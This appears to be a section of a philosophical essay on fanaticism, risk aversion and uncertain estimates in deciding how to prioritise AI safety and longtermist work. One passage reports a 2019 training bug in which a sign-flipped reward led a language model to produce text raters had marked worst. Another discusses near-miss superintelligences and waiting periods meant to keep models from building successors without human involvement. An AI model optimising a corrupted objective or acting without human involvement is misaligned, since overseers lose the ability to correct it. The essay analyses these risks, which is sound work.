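The most basic version of the rule fails even in simple cases. If the threshold is one in 100,000, someone with a ticket in a raffle with a million different prizes should ignore every prize. The results also depend on how finely people describe outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is above the threshold, but the chance of each specific way those years could go is below it.

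A better version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. That deals with the raffle, but not with the question of where to put the threshold. If it is one in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 still counts in full, so for any sure good, a large enough prize makes that chance better. It also follows that creating one happy life with a probability just above the threshold is better than creating 10⁸⁰ with a probability just below it. Beckstead and Thomas think that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and only those. Harris points out, in a *Summary* of Wilkinson's arguments, that people would also need impossibly precise estimates near the threshold.

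The mugger's offer may bother people because it is outlandish, rather than because it is improbable. Hájek and Jackson discuss a warlord who has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems much more reasonable here, though snow is extremely unlikely. Perhaps people should ignore outlandish possibilities but not merely improbable ones, though nobody has found a satisfactory test for which possibilities are outlandish.

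Small chances also add up. An AI company that ignored every one-in-a-million risk of disaster could take 100,000 such risks, which together would carry a nearly 10% chance of disaster. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small chances can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel argues that such people can avoid fanaticism only by having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

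Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) gives a more relaxed answer. He argues that people can use decision theory where it works and drop it when values become huge, since humans have managed without it for most of their history. That is sensible advice for someone facing the devil, but it gives no threshold for when a value is too large, and people could be tempted to drop the theory whenever they dislike its answer.

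### Small changes in ordinary probabilities

Pascal's mugging and the devil's last ticket offer a tiny chance of success. Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely look like this. A voter's favourite candidate may have a 50% chance of winning without the voter's help, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity's probability of survival might be 0.9 if Ann does nothing and 0.900001 if she acts.

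Someone who dislikes fanaticism may want a rule for these cases too, such as always preferring a sure benefit to a sufficiently small change in probability. Tarsney proves that such a rule has bad consequences. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and Ben always accepts a sure gain of 1 even if it comes with a one-in-three chance of losing 4.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
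| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds 1 to every outcome and takes 4 from one of them. Ben approves of every trade but ends up with 3 for certain instead of 4. No sensible person ignores a one-in-three chance, but someone who ignored chances of one in a million would also end up with a certain loss after a million such trades, if the amount taken in each trade were suitably larger.

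The proof needs only three assumptions: preferences shouldn't go in a circle, a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and any outcome could be at least slightly better. These are much weaker than the premises of the Egyptology argument, but the proof doesn't establish fanaticism. Tarsney suggests that people can leave some gambles unranked. Ben could then take the sure gain most of the time, as long as he kept track of his earlier choices and refused the trade that would leave him worse off than when he started.

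The result also weakens the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism. Ignoring extreme outcomes makes no difference if the chance of extinction is 50% and Ann can reduce it slightly, because both survival and extinction are too likely to ignore. A ceiling on value may not help either. If humanity will probably survive and reach a future close to the ceiling, saving one more life adds very little expected value, and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may add more.

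### Where AI work falls on the scale

Critics and defenders of AI work often have very different probabilities in mind. The table compares four of them with the chance of getting only heads in a series of fair coin tosses. It also shows how many lives would have to be at stake at each probability for the gamble to save one life in expectation.

| Chance | Heads in a row | Lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
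| 10% | About 3 | 10 |
| 1% | About 7 | 100 |
| One in a million | About 20 | 1 million |
| 10⁻²⁰ | About 66 | 10²⁰, or 12.5 billion times the world's population |

Probabilities of 10% and 1% are ordinary in decisions about risk. Doctors treat diseases that kill one patient in a hundred, and this isn't considered fanatical. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or a 1% chance of leading to a near-best future, governments can take these chances as seriously as any others of that size.

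Critics can answer that no single person controls the whole 10%. On the more optimistic estimate of an individual's share, one researcher might change it by one in a million, and so will almost certainly make no difference. But people often act on chances this small. Suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 50 million people $1,000 better off each. The vote's total expected benefit to them is $5,000, which justifies an hour's walk to the polling station. People also wear seat belts even if the belt has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving their life on a particular drive.

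Neither comparison is perfect. A driver who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime has about a 4% chance of needing the belt at some point, while most people have only one career. A career also takes far more time and effort than a vote. That gives Ann more reason to compare AI work with the other good she could do, but it doesn't make the work fanatical. Reducing the risk of extinction by even one in 100 million would save 80 of the people alive now in expectation, so she doesn't need to assume an astronomically good outcome to justify the work.

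Someone who ignores small probabilities has to decide whether to ignore unlikely outcomes or small chances of making a difference. If Ann lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%, every outcome still has a substantial probability, but her chance of making a difference is only one in a million. Her work therefore keeps its value if the rule applies to outcomes, but loses all of it if the rule applies to her chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, not about whether they made the difference themselves.

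The second rule also has bad results for groups. In the earlier example, 10,000 people each reduced the risk by one in a million. If each ignored chances below one in 100,000, none would do the work, and 80 million more lives would be lost in expectation. They could avoid this by judging the group's combined effect, so that each member's share would count. According to a *Summary* of one of her papers, Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority.

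Judging a group's efforts together doesn't justify every unlikely project. If all eight billion people alive each had a separate 10⁻²⁰ chance of bringing about some wonderful outcome, their combined chance would be less than one in ten billion. With a chance that small, only a vast future population could justify the effort. Bostrom has estimated that a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Anyone who acts on this calculation needs an answer to the charge of fanaticism.

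People who want to turn a good future into a near-best one may be accused of fanaticism sooner than people who work on survival, because everyone alive today could have a wonderful life in either future. If they think value has no upper limit, they may have to prefer a gamble with a tiny chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

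## Backfire, risk aversion and unreliable estimates

A 10% chance of success isn't always worth pursuing, though most people would take it seriously. The attempt could make something terrible more likely, and the 10% estimate could be wrong. Both problems affect work on a near-best future even when the case for that work doesn't rely on a tiny probability.

### A safe option and an ambitious one

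Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between two strategies for humanity. The safe one will probably lead to common-sense utopia, which they describe as a free, happy and peaceful society of a hundred billion people. The ambitious one will probably lead to a near-best future but could end in dystopia.

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
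| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Which option is better depends on how much each outcome is worth. The next table scores them on three moral views. All three give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. For simplicity, a near-best future also counts as 1, and dystopia counts as the worst feasible future.

| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
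|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Value has an upper and a lower limit | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Value has only an upper limit | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

In the second row, for example, the safe option scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and the ambitious option scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.6.

The ranking reverses between the first two rows because of the value given to common-sense utopia, not the risk of dystopia. If common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, so is a 90% chance of it. The safe option is better once common-sense utopia is worth more than about 0.61. On the second view, the safe option would be better even if the ambitious option carried no risk of dystopia, because its value is 0.77 and the ambitious option's would be 0.7.

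In the third row, dystopia outweighs everything else, so the ambitious option is worse than certain extinction unless its chance of dystopia is below 7 in 100,000.

Someone who finds the three views equally plausible might average their scores, which gives 0.53 for the safe option and about −333 for the ambitious one. Like the earlier average, this one is meaningful only if the views share a scale. Averaging the scores directly is like averaging prices in dollars, pounds and yen without converting them.

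One way to convert the scores is to assume that dystopia is equally bad on the first and third views, since suffering can get worse without limit on both. Then −1 on the first scale equals −10,000 on the third, so we multiply the scores in the first row by 10,000. If the two views with an upper limit keep their present scale, the averages become about 167 for the safe option and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

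Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a method that gives each moral view the same overall spread of values, which puts the safe option slightly ahead. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and on how plausible each moral view is, and still choose different options.

### When to launch a superintelligence

AI developers face a real choice of this kind. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now.

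In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

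But people don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They can wait while researchers make the system safer, although some people will die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

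(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and the risk falling by 20% a year (*r* ≈ 0.223), the stopping point is a risk of about 10%, which takes about seven years to reach from 50%. Another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but in the model, deaths from the delay would roughly cancel out that gain.

The model probably overstates that loss. Its death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. At the actual rate, the stopping point would be a risk of about 3%, though the death rate would rise as the people alive today got older.

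Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, then by the same reasoning it is better to wait until the risk from AI is below 0.5%, which would take about 21 years if the risk starts at 50%. Bostrom leaves this perspective for future work. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

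The gap between the two stopping points creates a problem for safety research. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish developers should accept more. Suppose a developer plans to launch when the risk falls to 10%, and a new technique suddenly halves the risk from 50% to 25%. The developer then launches about three years earlier, which brings the benefits forward but leaves the risk at launch at 10%. The technique would make the launch safer if the developer had been going to launch immediately anyway.

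In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations and ignoring much of what people want. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

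The comparison with surgery is weak on consent, because a surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed, while a launch would affect billions of people with different interests. Bostrom shows that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more reason to wait. He also accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Adding this caution to his models lengthens the waits, though not dramatically.

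### Slowing down without stopping

Bostrom's more detailed models suggest that a pause does the most good late in development. Once a system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to speed up their work, so safety improves quickly for a while before progress slows. He therefore favours an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

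He warns that pauses can backfire as well. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one. A national ban could drive the work into secret military projects. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a slowdown to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their systems, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

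La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from creating its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards.

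Suppose an industry-wide slowdown delayed superintelligence by six weeks when the risk was 10% and falling by 20% a year. The delay would lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, saving about 20 million of the people alive now in expectation. About 7 million people would die during those six weeks, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile. But if the risk were falling by only 1% a year, the delay would save fewer than a million people in expectation, and might cause more deaths than it prevented.

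So the case for a short delay depends on how quickly safety is improving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI can be built safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. This is a fair objection. If safety work is making little progress, a six-week delay achieves little, and people who care about future generations have reason to want a much longer one.

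### Nearly right can be worse than wrong

Alignment work could also backfire by only partly succeeding. A superintelligence whose goals had nothing to do with human values might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create suffering. One whose goals were close to human values would care about conscious beings, and if it were wrong about how to treat them, it could fill the future with suffering. People who worry about this call it a *near miss*.

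Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the score while they were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

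Suppose a research programme raises the chance of a good future from 20% to 30%, but also raises the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 1.1%. Humanity goes extinct in the remaining cases. If the good future is worth 1 and the near miss is worth −*k*, the programme adds

0.1 − 0.01*k*

The programme does more harm than good if a near miss is more than ten times as bad as the good future is good. MacAskill tentatively thinks bad things deserve four to ten times as much weight as good things. If the two futures are equally large, the programme does some net good at a weight of four and none at ten.

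These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely a near miss is. Alignment research can also make near misses less likely. For instance, engineers can test for reversed scores, and people have a chance to fix mistakes before they spread if the system lets them correct it. The argument is a reason to prefer some kinds of alignment work to others, but it doesn't show that the field as a whole does harm.

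Keeping humans in control wouldn't remove the danger of suffering either. Tomasik expects any technologically advanced civilisation to run huge numbers of "suffering subroutines", which are small processes that run inside larger programs and may be able to suffer. Even a compromise that satisfied most human groups might ignore these subroutines.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Expected value gives a 1% chance of gaining 100 units the same weight as a 1% chance of losing 100. Some philosophers think people can reasonably be more cautious. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but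 choosing the first seems rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows this. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the value is

*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

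The function *R* describes a person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have *R*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. With this function, the second reserve is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 species to Sheila, so she should choose the first.

Pettigrew applies this to human extinction. Work that helps humanity survive makes a long happy future more likely, but it may also make a long miserable one slightly more likely, since both require people to survive. Suppose the happy future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the miserable future −1. A project adds three percentage points to the chance of the happy future and one to the chance of the miserable one. The table shows its effect from two starting points, with *R*(*p*) = *p*².

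| | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects, without the project | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.09 | −0.010 |
| Poor prospects, with the project | 13% | 85% | 2% | 0.11 | −0.023 |
| Good prospects, without the project | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.230 |
| Good prospects, with the project | 53% | 45% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.241 |

The first risk-weighted value, for example, is −1 + 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ −0.010. The project always raises the expected value, but it lowers the risk-weighted value if humanity's prospects are poor. In that case, a cautious person would even prefer certain extinction, which scores 0. If the prospects are good, the same person should support the project.

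Pettigrew's example assumes very poor prospects, with a one-in-a-million chance of a long happy future and a one-in-a-billion chance of a long miserable one. A donation to a charity that promotes a long happy future raises the probability of the happy future by three in ten billion and of the miserable one by one in ten billion. He calculates that a moderately cautious donor, who values Sheila's gamble at about 35 species, should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. On his figures, even a donor who values the gamble at 47 species should do so.

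So the conclusion doesn't require much caution, but it does depend on thinking that a happy future is unlikely. Someone who gives a very good future a 10% or 50% chance can't assume Pettigrew's result applies. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to conclude. Many readers will treat the result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

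Buchak draws a different conclusion from the same theory. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that people who must choose should prioritize preventing extinction over improving the health of people alive today, but prioritize present health over raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. If she is right, risk aversion is a stronger reason against trying to make the long-term future wonderful than against trying to prevent extinction.

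### Whose caution counts?

Pettigrew also has an argument for people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. They all care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. The leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though the other five would go on. He concludes that when a decision could seriously harm other people, their attitudes to risk should count, and cautious attitudes should count for more. Future generations will probably include many cautious people, so this principle might require everyone to act cautiously on their behalf.

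Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the hikers' case, which is that people shouldn't expose others to serious danger without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient usually is.

They add that the attitudes of future people can't always guide a decision, because the decision may affect which people will exist. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to be cautious about risk. Or they can wait and have a different child, who is certain to be fairly satisfied and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude implies that they should have made the other choice, because caution supports the certain outcome and love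 of risk supports the gamble.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last reply applies even to very cautious people. Someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent dictatorship, war and factory farming. Moving one percentage point of probability from a miserable future to a happy one is better than moving it to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. They also point out that humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, so trying to hasten its end would probably involve violence and destruction, which could make a long miserable future more likely.

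### Estimates that look good because they are wrong

The discussion so far has taken the estimates as given, but people who choose the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten projects would each save exactly 100 lives, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 146. A donor who picks that project expects to save about 146 lives but saves 100. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even if each estimate on its own is equally likely to be too high or too low.

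The curse favours speculative projects. Suppose the estimates for five of the ten projects have errors with a standard deviation of 5, and the estimates for the other five, which are more speculative, have errors with a standard deviation of 50. Although all ten are equally good, one of the speculative projects will have the highest estimate about 95% of the time. Work on the long-run future is more speculative than almost anything else people donate to.

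The usual remedy is to move uncertain estimates towards what is normal for projects of that type. Karnofsky made the case for this in a 2011 essay on why donors shouldn't take expected value estimates literally. If the values of projects follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and an estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation *e*, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

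Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study finds that a health project is worth 10, with an error of 1. A rough calculation puts an AI project at 1,000, with an error of 1,000. After adjustment, the health project is worth 5.5 and the AI project about 1.001. The estimate of 1,000 is so unreliable that it should barely change our view of the AI project's value.

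This result depends on the bell curve, which makes a project worth 1,000 almost impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the cost-effectiveness of health projects seems to have a "fat tail", meaning that a few are far better than most. Suppose projects typically differ by a factor of ten, and the estimate of 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the bell curve applies to the number of zeros instead of the values themselves, the adjusted estimate is about 32, which is much lower than 1,000 but still puts the AI project ahead of the health project.

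So scepticism about speculative estimates justifies reducing them but not ignoring them. How much to reduce them depends on how common extremely effective projects are, and donors have little evidence about this for work on AI.

### Whether the effects last

The value of improving the long-run future also depends on how long the improvement lasts. Tarsney calls the difficulty of predicting this the *epistemic challenge* to longtermism. A good constitution for a future society would be worth much less if a war or revolution were likely to destroy it within a century.

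Suppose some event has a fixed chance each year of erasing an improvement. If the chance is 1%, the improvement lasts 100 years on average, and if it is one in a million, the improvement lasts a million years. Someone who is 99% confident of the first figure and 1% confident of the second should expect it to last about 10,100 years, but 99% of that total comes from the case they consider unlikely. Tarsney used more detailed models and similarly concluded that longtermist work can have high expected value even though later events might erase its benefits, but that on some plausible assumptions this value depends on small probabilities of enormous benefits.

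Preventing extinction partly avoids the problem, since extinction is permanent and survival gives people a chance of further progress. But *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing a disaster may mostly lead to futures only slightly better than the disaster, and needn't make an astronomically good future much more likely. That could be true if the survivors were left with a ruined or badly governed world. But if a single lucky intervention prevented the disaster and left everything else intact, the survivors' prospects might be as good as anyone else's.

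The philosopher David Thorstad has a related criticism. Suppose each century of human history is worth 1 unit and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its history from now on is 1/*r*, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/*r*. That is 1 unit if the risk is 1% a century, but only 0.05 units if the risk is 20%, because another disaster will probably follow soon.

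Higher risk can therefore make the work less valuable. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad thinks people who want to prioritize reducing these risks should stop trying to convince others that the risks are already high, because that claim helps their opponents.

But the risk may be high now and low later. If it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 10,000 units, so lowering the present risk by one percentage point adds about 100. Anyone who makes this reply needs a reason to expect the danger to pass. A well-aligned superintelligence might end it by preventing wars and pandemics, but new technology could also bring new dangers. In either case, the criticism concerns only the value of future centuries. Lowering the risk of extinction by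 one percentage point would still save an expected 80 million people alive today.

### Not knowing whether the work helps or harms

Sometimes people can't tell whether the long-run effects of an action are good or bad. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple kind from a complex kind. Holding a door open for a stranger is an example of the simple kind. It may change when they get home, which child they conceive, and the course of history, but you have no more reason to expect the child to become a tyrant than a great scientist, so you can ignore both possibilities.

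In the complex kind, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, Amodei believes that a leading AI company can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Someone thinking of working for such a company can't assume that these two effects cancel out.

Doubts like this apply even to preventing extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that reducing the risk could do more harm than good in expectation, and that its value depends partly on how humanity would otherwise die out. For instance, a disaster that destroyed all life on Earth would also end the suffering of wild animals. Someone who thinks this suffering outweighs everything good in the animals' lives would judge that disaster differently from one that killed only humans.

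Suppose a project adds 10 units of value if it helps and takes away 10 if it backfires. If the chance that it helps is 60%, its expected value is 2. But if the evidence supports any figure from 40% to 70% equally well, the expected value could be anything from −2 to 4. Some philosophers conclude that people can't use expected value to decide whether to support the project.

One reply is that people should use their best guess, because they have to act anyway and even doing nothing has unknown long-run effects. This is convincing when they have a best guess, but if they have only a range, picking a number from it would be arbitrary. People can also give more weight to effects they understand. Preventing a disaster that would kill everyone alive has an obvious benefit whatever happens in a million years, while work meant only to improve the distant future has no comparable benefit.

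### Spreading effort over several aims

Combining projects can reduce some of these doubts. Suppose a campaign for emergency AI rules does a lot of good if superintelligence arrives soon, but discredits later warnings if it arrives late. Suppose also that a programme to train young researchers does a lot of good if superintelligence arrives late, but takes experts away from urgent work if it arrives soon.

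| | Superintelligence arrives soon | Superintelligence arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| All the money to the campaign | 10 | −4 |
| All the money to the training programme | −4 | 10 |
| Half to each | 3 | 3 |

If the chance of an early arrival could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the expected value of either project alone could be anywhere from −1.2 to 7.2. A donor who divides the money between the two gets 3 whatever the chance is, so they know they are doing some good even though they can't tell which project is better.

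Cautious people have a further reason to consider their choices together. Pettigrew gives Sheila a second trip, on which she can again see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The first gamble succeeds only if the birds' migration hasn't started, and the second only if it has. If she judges each trip separately, she chooses the certain 49 both times and sees 98 species. If she takes both gambles, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew says a cautious person who knows both choices are coming will plan for them together and take both gambles.

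Spreading effort also makes sense when each extra dollar or researcher achieves less than the one before. Karnofsky has argued, partly for this reason, that large foundations should divide their money between different worldviews instead of giving everything to the one that looks best in a speculative calculation. An individual has less need to do this, because the field as a whole can spread its effort. If other people already work on dictatorship and pandemics, someone who is good at alignment research can specialise in it.

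Combining projects works best when they fail in different circumstances. If every project depends on the same mistaken assumption about AI, supporting ten of them gives little more protection than supporting one. A terrible risk also doesn't become acceptable just because it makes up a small share of the combination. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of taking Moorhouse and MacAskill's safe option and a 1% chance of taking the ambitious one. On the view that limits only how good things can get, the combination scores about −9, which is worse than extinction. Someone with that view should start by making dystopia less likely, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend.
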